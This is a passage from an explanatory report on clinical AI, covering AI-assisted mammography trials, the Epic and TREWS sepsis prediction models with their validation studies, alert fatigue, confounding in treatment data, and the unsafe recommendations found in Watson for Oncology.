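
The types of cancer found are somewhat reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, meaning that they had grown into surrounding tissue, and most of the increase was in small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning that they had not grown into surrounding tissue, and none of that increase was in the lowest grade. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel took this pattern to suggest real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. ScienceBlog's *AI Catches More Breast Cancers and Cuts Radiologist Workload by Nearly Half*, however, notes that the AI group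 had more in situ cancers and more of the slower-growing "luminal A" invasive cancers at screening, and no fewer of either afterwards.

### PRAIM, a larger study without randomisation

The German PRAIM study, by Eisemann and colleagues, covered 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Some of its authors work for Vara, the company that makes the software. Two radiologists still read every scan, and each could choose whether to use Vara's viewer.

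The viewer labelled more than half of the scans "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these scans to be normal, the viewer showed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Showing the alert only after the first judgement was meant to limit automation bias. Radiologists changed their minds about 1,077 women after an alert, and 204 of these women turned out to have cancer.

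The researchers estimated that radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, 17.6% more than the 5.7 found without it. Radiologists using AI recalled slightly fewer women, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3, but this difference was not statistically significant.

These figures are adjusted, and the adjustment makes a large difference. Radiologists could see the "normal" label before choosing a viewer, and some read the easy scans in Vara's viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. The scans read without AI therefore contained more cancers. The researchers learned of this during the study, dropped their planned analysis and gave more weight to comparable scans. Before adjustment, the detection rate was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, and the recall rate was 44.5 with AI and 38.4 without. The correction held up in several checks, including a test with a sham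 intervention, but the results depend on the statistical model more than MASAI's do.

Overdiagnosis is also a greater concern in PRAIM. In situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women and accounted for more than half of the total increase. The smaller rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2, could have been due to chance.

### Clearing scans with no human reader

In both studies at least one radiologist looked at every scan. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans that the software labelled normal. Radiologists' reading workload would have fallen by 57% and recalls by 15%, and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among about 155,000 scans labelled normal, or one in roughly 7,700. This count leaves out any cancer that both the software and the radiologists missed.

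*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the idea in a working screening programme in Córdoba, Spain. The trial enrolled 31,301 women and compared two methods of reading the same scans in parallel. One was ordinary double reading. In the other, Transpara alone classified every scan it scored from 1 to 7 as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with its help.

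OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that Transpara cleared 19,917 scans, which cut the number of readings by 63.6%. The AI method found 30 more cancers than double reading (228 versus 198) but recalled about 220 more women (5.5% versus 4.8%). The increase in recalls was larger than the limit the researchers had set in advance, so the method failed that part of the test.

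Double reading found 24 cancers that the AI method missed, and the AI method found 54 that double reading missed. Transpara had cleared the scans for 11 of the 24, and most of those 11 cancers were subtle. Nine were on tomosynthesis scans, which combine X-rays from several angles into a partly three-dimensional picture. The software's errors did not harm these women, because radiologists also read every scan. For the same reason, the trial could not measure what would happen to interval cancers if radiologists did not read every scan.

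Vara's software now has a European certificate to clear some mammograms on its own, but German practice is harder to change because the binding national guideline described by Eisemann and colleagues requires two readers.

### Should software clear low-risk scans alone?

Supporters can point out that the current system also misses cancers, and in Córdoba it missed more than the AI method did. Time spent on low-risk scans also leaves radiologists less time for women who need a biopsy or an explanation. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, a British modelling study, found that replacing both human readers with AI was very likely the most cost-effective option, saving the health service about £26 million a year. Keeping both readers and adding AI gave women the largest health gain, but at too high a cost. According to the study, the gains in accuracy are small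 and might shrink in routine use.

Opponents can argue more strongly that the evidence is limited than that the software is inaccurate. Because cancer is rare, measuring how often software wrongly clears a scan requires screening a very large number of women. In Córdoba, 11 cancers were found among 19,917 cleared scans, or about one in 1,800, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 1,000 to one in 3,600. Overall accuracy is almost useless for judging the software, since a program that called every mammogram normal would be right more than 99% of the time.

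Results from one place may not hold in another. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2025, measured how well software working alone ranked scans with cancer above scans without it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the average was about 0.89, but the expected range in a new setting was 0.73 to 0.96. The review concludes that each programme should test the software on its own patients, and that the evidence does not support replacing the radiologist. Each update to the software could also change which cancers it misses, and Vara updated its AI models three times during PRAIM.

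Missing a cancer is worse than recalling a woman unnecessarily. A woman wrongly recalled has an anxious week or two and perhaps a needle biopsy. A woman wrongly cleared may not be examined again for two years, and some breast cancers, unlike most diabetic eye disease, become dangerous in that time. This is a reason to set the cut-off for clearing scans very low, but it does not by itself require a human reader. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe a Norwegian study of old scans in which such a cut-off would have removed about 70% of human reading and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Whether 2.7% is acceptable depends on what the programme does with the time it saves.

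It is also unclear who would be liable for a mistake. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for harm caused by an AI system, and another 41% expected the radiologist and the manufacturer to share it. A radiologist has little reason to accept liability for scans that no radiologist saw. The maker of the first autonomous eye-screening system accepted liability for the system's errors, but claims over missed breast cancers are likely to be much more expensive.

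Many women also want a person to read their mammograms. *Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence* surveyed about 1,500 patients at a breast clinic. Two thirds opposed AI as the only reader, and 66% preferred a radiologist even if AI were more accurate. Most (61%) were content with a radiologist and AI reading together. According to *Developing a Typology of Women's Attitudes Towards AI Use*, Swedish women strongly supported even fully autonomous reading, while support was lower in Britain, the Netherlands and Italy.

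For now, most programmes that adopt AI keep one human reader on every scan. Several programmes in Sweden and Denmark already use AI. New Italian guidelines let software decide whether a mammogram gets one reader or two (AuntMinnieEurope, *Italy issues guidelines on how to use breast AI*). In Britain, a trial with 700,000 women at 30 sites is testing AI in place of the second reader (Yesil 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*). One reader is a weaker safeguard than two, especially if that reader has already seen a low score from the AI, and radiologists who read fewer scans without AI may lose some skill.

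### The forecast that radiologists would not be needed

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind these programs, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that software would read images better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten.

Hospitals kept hiring radiologists. Deena Mousa's 2025 article *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 posts in diagnostic radiology that year, 4% more than the year before, and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015, making radiology the second-best-paid medical specialty in the country. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

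He was partly right about images. In mammography, software now does about as well as a radiologist in many studies, though it took closer to ten years than five. The forecast about jobs failed because reading images is only one of a radiologist's tasks. Radiologists also choose which scan a patient needs, perform biopsies, discuss findings with surgeons and explain results to patients. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. If software took over half of that work, it would free 18% of a radiologist's time, which a hospital with unfilled posts and a queue of patients would quickly use.

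In MASAI, AI reduced the work of reading scans but slightly increased the work that followed. Radiologists did 48,444 fewer readings in the AI group, but they held 65 more consensus meetings and recalled 83 more women, each of whom needed further tests. Gommers, the first author of the final report, said in the journal's press release that the results do not support replacing health professionals, because the method still needs at least one radiologist for each scan.

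The job figures don't prove that radiologists are safe from automation, because they come from years when almost no software could legally report a scan without a radiologist. A screening programme whose radiologists stopped reading 60% of its mammograms would need fewer hours of their work. Doctors also disagree about which tasks to hand over to AI. In *AI Reads First* (2026), the physician Blackstone criticises two radiologists at the University of Pennsylvania who want AI to do the paperwork and people to read the images. Blackstone argues that missed cancers come from errors in reading images rather than from paperwork.

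## Predicting sepsis in hospital patients

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's uncontrolled response to an infection. It played a part in about 21.4 million deaths worldwide in 2021, nearly a third of all deaths, according to *Machine learning for predicting mortality in patients with sepsis*. It can begin at any hour of a hospital stay, often in a patient who came in for something else, so a program that looks for it has to keep checking, whereas in breast screening someone reads one set of images once. Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics and fluids, which they need to give quickly. Estimates of the rise in mortality for each hour of delay range from 4%, in Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, to about 8%, in *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate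 medical trainees*.

Hundreds of American hospitals therefore run software that monitors every patient's health record and warns staff when sepsis looks likely. This is decision support, since a nurse or doctor decides what to do about each warning.

### Three definitions of one condition

In one hypothetical case, a 70-year-old woman has a temperature of 38.1°C, a pulse of 104 and slightly fast breathing two days after a hip operation. All three can happen after surgery. A blood test shows that her kidneys are working less well than when she arrived, and the night nurse has typed that she seemed muddled. Each finding has a harmless explanation, but together they may be early signs of sepsis from a urine infection. They were recorded hours apart in different parts of her record, and her confusion appears only as a sentence in the nurse's note.

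No single test settles the matter. A laboratory can try to grow bacteria from her blood, but blood cultures take a long time and miss many infections. Researchers who want to count cases afterwards use rules that a computer can apply to the records, and experts have written several. Dutta and colleagues applied three of them to the same 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham group in 2024:

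| Definition | What the record must show | Main use | Visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | An order for a culture, antibiotics, and worsening organ function | Research and model building | 5,832 (2.9%) |
| SEP-1 | Two signs of inflammation, such as fever and a fast pulse, and organ dysfunction | Quality reports on US hospitals | 2,366 (1.2%) |
| Adult Sepsis Event | A culture, sustained antibiotics, and organ dysfunction | Public health statistics | 3,881 (2.0%) |

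About two and a half times as many cases meet the Sepsis-3 definition as meet SEP-1. Definitions also differ on when sepsis begins. The median onset was 1.7 hours after arrival under the Adult Sepsis Event rule and 5.8 hours under SEP-1, so a warning three hours after arrival could come after onset under the first rule but before it under the second.

Another weakness of Sepsis-3 and the Adult Sepsis Event rule as reference standards is that both infer an infection from a clinician's orders for cultures and antibiotics. If nobody on the ward recognised a patient's sepsis, that patient doesn't count as a case, and a model's correct prediction of it isn't counted as correct.

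### From a health record to a risk score

The most widely used warning program comes from Epic Systems, whose health record software more than half of American hospitals use. Epic released the first version of its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, having built it on the records of more than 400,000 patient visits at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. It used logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each item in the record a weight, adds up the weighted items and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

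risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)).

Each x is an item in the patient's record, such as the pulse or a laboratory result, each w is that item's weight, and a is a constant. Training means choosing the weights that best separate past patients who had sepsis from those who didn't. About every 15 minutes, the program recalculates the result for each patient and shows it as a score from 0 to 100. The hospital picks a cut-off, and a score at or above it sets off an alert. A higher cut-off means fewer false alarms but more missed cases.

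Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the model scored a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off or on how common sepsis is, so it doesn't show how many alerts will be wrong. Epic told its customers that its model reached an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

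### The 2021 test at Michigan

Epic did not publish the details of the model, and hospitals had little independent evidence about it. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test on 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults in their own hospital. The AUROC was 0.63. The hospital sent an alert at a score of 6 or more, and the results at that cut-off, worked out from the published figures, were:

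| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert for 18% of all patients. About 12% of the alerts were for patients who had sepsis.

Even the correct alerts were mostly of little use, because doctors had given timely antibiotics to 660 of the 843 patients the model caught. The model could therefore have improved care for at most 183 patients, or one in every 38 it flagged. Doctors also gave timely antibiotics to about 60% of the patients it missed. The remaining patients, nearly 700 people, most needed a warning system because both the model and the doctors were slow to spot their sepsis.

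Epic disputed the conclusions. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company said that Michigan's low cut-off would produce more false positives, and cited a study at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked the model to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. The complaint about the cut-off is weak because Epic itself recommended a value between 5 and 8, and a higher one would have missed even more than the two thirds of cases the model missed in the study.

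### What the first version had learned

Part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's comes from the label, the outcome a model is trained to predict. Singh explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it. Billing habits differ between hospitals and departments, so a model trained on them partly learns who gets billed for sepsis. Epic also set the start of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes fail to do.

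The same problem arose outside hospital wards, in an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help from nurses. It ranked patients by how much their care was likely to cost. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores of almost 50,000 patients with their health. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Health systems had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care, so the algorithm gave them lower scores. It predicted cost quite accurately for both groups, but cost was a poor measure of illness. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of the patients chosen for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

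Epic's first version also relied on clues that exist only because a doctor already suspects the disease. Suppose the doctor treating the woman with the hip operation suspects she has sepsis and orders antibiotics. If antibiotics are among the model's inputs, her score jumps, and the model "predicts" what the doctor has just decided. This looks like an early warning because she may not meet the formal criteria for sepsis for another hour.

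Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's accuracy came from such clues. They used 77,582 stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. The researchers scored the model three times, each time throwing away more of the later predictions:

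| Predictions counted | AUROC | Cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians suspected sepsis, Epic's model did no better than guessing. Part of the drop in its performance occurs because the record holds less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues checked this by building a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, age and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUROC of Epic's model fell further, which suggests that Epic's model depended more on what clinicians were doing.

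Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found something similar in two county emergency departments in Texas. The model's first version caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, and half of its alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun.

### The second version

Epic released a new model in 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that the company changed its definition of sepsis to match the international consensus, Sepsis-3. Epic also replaced the single weighted sum with gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. Trees can pick up combinations, such as a pulse that is worrying only when blood pressure is falling. Epic chose 66 inputs from about 900 candidates. Hospitals can also retrain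 the model on their own past patients before switching it on.

Wong also led the largest test of the new version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, each of which had retrained the model on its own data. When both versions scored the same patients, the new one reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the system, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With the cut-off set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version.

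Two other tests gave similar results. Dutta and colleagues, whose hospitals had also retrained the model, found an AUROC of 0.89 under Sepsis-3. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found 0.86 at three Boston-area hospitals that had not retrained it. Dutta and colleagues' result also varied with the definition of sepsis, as the same scores gave 0.94 under SEP-1 and 0.85 under the Adult Sepsis Event rule.

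The new version relies much less on doctors already suspecting sepsis. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a test for lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when organs are short of oxygen), the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. When the model was right, it was typically 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the clinicians. Dutta and colleagues repeated Kamran's analysis and found little or no drop in AUROC when they cut off the data at cultures or antibiotics, but under the Sepsis-3 definition it dropped to 0.75 when they cut off the data at the first lactate test.

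These figures leave out some of the sickest patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count has come back, because those scores are unreliable. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded anyone who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count, which removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. A cut-off that catches 60% of the remaining cases therefore catches only about 42% of all cases.

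According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### One hospital's cut-off in another hospital

The four systems in Wong's study ran the same product but got different results from it:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
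| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who have sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have missed far more than 40% of its sepsis cases. The risk that corresponds to a score of 37 varies between hospitals, so the score can't be read as a 37% risk.

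This is distribution shift, and judging by the table, it may come from differences in the hospitals' patients. Michigan and Oregon contributed only large referral hospitals, which treat complicated patients who often develop sepsis during a long stay. Emory and MetroHealth saw more people who arrived with an infection from home. A patient with fever and low blood pressure stands out in an emergency department, but almost everyone in intensive care has abnormal readings, so a model has less information to distinguish between them. Dutta and colleagues found the same pattern within one hospital group. For predictions eight hours ahead, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

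An earlier study of more than 800,000 visits to nine hospitals also found that the first version performed worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, several illnesses or cancer, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Cancer treatment can cause fevers and abnormal blood counts without any infection, so these signs are weaker evidence of sepsis in patients being treated for cancer.

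Moving a model abroad adds practical problems. In *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock*, Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues (2022) tried to bring TREWScore, an American score, to a Dutch hospital and had difficulties with the type of patient, the inputs and the outcome the score was meant to predict. Retraining on local data helps with all of this, but the hospital needs enough past cases and staff who can check the result.

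### Alert fatigue

The second version clearly ranks patients better, but most of its alerts are still wrong because sepsis affects only a few patients in a hundred. Dutta and colleagues tried every possible cut-off and found none at which more than half of the flagged patients had sepsis.

According to Tuttle's figures, the model would have flagged about 4,480 patients at the three hospitals over 77 days with a cut-off of 25, or 58 a day. Eight of those 58 had sepsis. If a clinician took ten minutes to check each of the other 50, the false alarms would use up more than eight hours of work a day.

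That calculation assumes one alert per patient, but the model issues a new score every 15 minutes. In the 2021 study, clinicians who responded every time the score passed the cut-off would have had to make 109 assessments to find one patient who developed sepsis in the next four hours. For the new version, Wong and colleagues reported that it took 24 to 69 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within four hours, and 21 to 35 to find one who did within twelve.

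Researchers usually test these models on each patient's highest score, which hides much of the problem because it shows only whether the model ever flagged the patient. When Tuttle and colleagues instead judged the scores hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. To reduce the number of alerts, hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first, as Wong and colleagues recommend. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, close to guessing. Alerts are most common just after admission, and an early false alarm can mute a later correct one.

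People who receive mostly false alarms start to ignore them, which is called alert fatigue. In a survey, many trainee doctors found their hospital's sepsis alerts disruptive and unhelpful. A review of a children's intensive care unit, *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening*, found that alerts came more than twice as often as they should have, often after the staff had already recognised the sepsis. Routine breathing treatments set off about 15% of the alerts. Nurses may start to close the alert without doing the check, according to the review.

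A 15% chance of sepsis easily justifies a few minutes at the bedside, but it is a much weaker reason to give strong antibiotics, which can cause side effects and encourage resistant bacteria. Dutta and colleagues found that the model brought a net benefit only when a false alarm did little harm. Wong and colleagues therefore suggest having a nurse quickly check the patient after an alert and before any treatment.

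### Predictions that change the outcome

It is hard to measure whether an alert was right because the alert is supposed to change what happens to the patient. Suppose the model flags the woman with the hip operation, and her doctor orders a culture and antibiotics to be safe. Those two orders meet half of the Sepsis-3 definition. If a painkiller then makes her kidneys worse, she is recorded as having sepsis, and the false alarm counts as a success. But if she really has an infection and the early antibiotics cure it before her organs fail, she never meets the definition, and the alert that helped her counts as a false alarm.

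Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that such feedback can conceal harm. In one of their examples, doctors have been giving all cancer patients radiotherapy, and a model trained on the records correctly predicts that those with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. The hospital stops giving these patients radiotherapy to spare them the burden of treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond best to radiation, so the patients die sooner than they would have with it. Because the model predicted early deaths, it still looks accurate when checked. They also prove that if a model's predicted risks match the observed rates both before and after doctors start acting on it, then acting on it has not changed the outcomes.

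Wong and colleagues tested the new sepsis model while staff were already receiving its alerts, which they acknowledge may have made it look more accurate than it is. The effect seems to have been modest, because sepsis rates at the four systems stayed close to their earlier levels and the new alerts replaced existing ones rather than adding to them. Dutta and Tuttle avoided the problem by hiding the model's scores from clinicians, and their AUROCs fall within Wong's range.

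Silent testing shows whether a model ranks patients well, but researchers have to compare outcomes to learn whether patients do better when staff see the alerts.

### TREWS at Johns Hopkins

The best-known evidence that sepsis alerts can save lives comes from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, or TREWS, which Suchi Saria and colleagues developed at Johns Hopkins University. Saria founded the company that sells it. At one hospital, TREWS replaced a simple rule that produced a pop-up whenever a patient had two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, a study based on interviews with 20 clinicians there. When TREWS flags a patient, it prompts a doctor or another senior clinician to record whether they agree that the patient may have sepsis, then helps them track treatment.

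Clinicians did respond to TREWS. *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2022) reports that the system flagged 82% of sepsis cases, and that clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and agreed with 38% of those, which gives them a reason to keep reading the alerts. The 38% isn't directly comparable with the 12% of alerts that were correct at Michigan, because Johns Hopkins measured the alerts against clinicians' opinions and Michigan used a computed definition.

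Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) then looked at deaths, in *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes*. TREWS monitored about 590,000 patients at five hospitals, and the analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it had flagged before they received antibiotics. The researchers compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with the rest. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower in the group with prompt confirmation, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

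All of these patients had an alert, so the study compared quick responses with slow ones and had no group without TREWS. Clinicians did not choose at random which patients got a quick response. An August 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, points out that they probably responded faster to patients who were more obviously ill or more clearly infected, and on better-staffed shifts. These factors affect survival with or without the software, and they could bias the result in either direction, because obviously ill patients are more likely to die, while a clear infection is easier to treat and a well-staffed ward is safer. Statistical adjustment can correct for blood pressure but hardly for how busy the ward was. The review rated the study at serious risk of bias. Also, a doctor who confirmed an alert within an hour may have been about to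 diagnose sepsis anyway.

Studies that compare a hospital before and after it introduces alerts avoid this bias but have another. Extra attention to sepsis leads staff to record milder cases. If 20 of 100 recorded patients die, and the hospital then also records 25 mild cases it would previously have missed, the death rate falls from 20% to 16% without any life saved. Dutta and colleagues raise this objection to a study of the first version of Epic's model, in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44%. A before-and-after study of a different model reported 17% fewer deaths than expected, after adjusting for the mix of patients, the season and longer trends. The adjustment makes the result more credible, though other changes at the same hospital could still explain part of it.

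### Randomised trials

A few trials have assigned the alerts at random. MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland, randomised about 600 emergency patients so that staff saw the first version's warnings for only some of them. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* says the trial strengthens the case for such systems.

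This success is surprising given how badly the model did at Michigan, but the setting probably explains much of it. The trial took place in an emergency department, where sepsis is easiest to recognise, and the first version had an AUROC of 0.77 in a later test there. The alert also went to a pharmacist, who could prepare the antibiotics. But the trial had only 600 patients, far too few to measure an effect on deaths.

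In Thailand, researchers compared a machine-learning alert with usual care in a cluster-randomised trial, which assigns groups rather than individuals. According to *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, 68% of patients with sepsis in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% with usual care. Faster antibiotics should help patients, but this is an inference from other research.

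The strongest randomised evidence on deaths comes from an alert that uses no machine learning. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi et al., 2024) studied about 60,000 patients on 45 wards at five Saudi hospitals. The wards switched on the alert in random order. It went off when a patient had two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. After adjustment, patients were 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days when the alert was on. The rule is cruder than either of Epic's models, which suggests that much of the benefit of a sepsis alert may come from getting somebody to go to the bedside and act. Nobody has yet run a trial of that size on a machine-learning alert, so it is unknown whether better predictions would save more lives than this simple rule.

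## Recommending treatment: Watson for Oncology and the AI Clinician

After a sepsis alert, the doctor still has to choose a treatment. Software that recommends treatments is harder to check than software that reads mammograms. A biopsy can show whether a suspicious shadow was cancer, but no test can show whether a patient who died on one drug would have lived on another, because the record contains only what happened under the treatment the doctor gave.

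### Why a good drug can look deadly

Suppose a hospital has the records of 200 patients with the same infection. Half were severely ill and half mildly ill, and doctors gave a certain drug mostly to the severe cases:

| | Treated | Treated patients who died | Untreated | Untreated patients who died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Mild | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
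| All | 100 | 33 (33%) | 100 | 18 (18%) |

The drug lowers the death rate in both groups, but the bottom row alone makes it look as if the drug nearly doubles the risk of dying. This is confounding by indication, the bias that arises because doctors give sicker patients more treatment.

If the records include how ill each patient was, a statistician can correct the bias by weighting the patients. Doctors treated 80% of the severe patients, so each treated severe patient counts 1/0.8, or 1.25, times. They treated only 20% of the mild patients, so each treated mild patient counts five times. If everyone had been treated, an estimated 45 of the 200 patients would have died (32 × 1.25 + 1 × 5). The same calculation for the untreated patients gives 60 deaths if no one had been treated. Treating everyone would therefore have prevented 15 deaths.

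The correction fails if the doctor treated a patient because the patient looked grey but nobody recorded it. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) point out in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that no statistical check can prove that the data include every factor behind the doctors' choices. Someone who knows the disease has to judge whether they do.

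A randomised trial avoids the problem by letting chance decide who gets the drug, but a trial can compare only a few strategies. In intensive care, doctors adjust several treatments for days. With 25 possible dose combinations every four hours, there are more than 10²⁵ ways to treat a patient over three days. Developers of software that recommends treatment have therefore mostly trained it on expert opinion, as IBM did with Watson for Oncology, or on old patient records, as a team at Imperial College London did with the AI Clinician.

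### Watson for Oncology

Watson for Oncology was an IBM product that advised cancer doctors. It shared its name with an earlier IBM system, Watson, which won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson for Oncology sorted a patient's treatment options into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended" (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019, *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer*). In 2018 IBM said that the product covered 13 cancers and that 230 hospitals around the world used it (Advisory Board, 2018, *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals*).

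Hospitals tested it by comparing its advice with that of their own tumour boards, the meetings at which specialists settle a patient's treatment. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* collects several of the results:

| Cancer | India | Thailand | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 96% | 91% | 97% |
| Breast | 93% | 76% | 79% |
| Colon | 81% | 89% (with rectal) | not given |
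| Rectal | 93% | 89% (with colon) | not given |
| Stomach | not given | 78% | not given |

A larger Thai study of 590 cases found about 80% agreement overall, but only 56% for past cases of cervical cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* reports that in Shanghai, Watson's recommendations matched the specialists' for 91% of 250 patients with bowel cancer, but for only 72% of those with stage II rectal cancer.

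These rates are hard to interpret. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies with 2,463 patients. Its main analysis counted a match whenever the doctors' choice was among Watson's "recommended" or "for consideration" options, and a system that lists several reasonable options will often match by that measure. Many of the mismatches also had little to do with medical skill. In Thailand they often came from regional guidelines, and in China the main cause was financial.

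The larger problem is that agreement with doctors does not measure benefit to patients. If Watson agrees with the tumour board, the patient gets the treatment she would have had anyway. Watson could improve care only where it disagreed and was right, but an agreement rate counts those cases as failures.

In July 2018 the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM slide decks that the deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health had presented the previous summer, according to KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients*. IBM's medical specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" while the company was promoting the product. In one example that STAT described, Watson suggested chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding,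 although bevacizumab can itself cause fatal bleeding. No patients were harmed, according to *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018).

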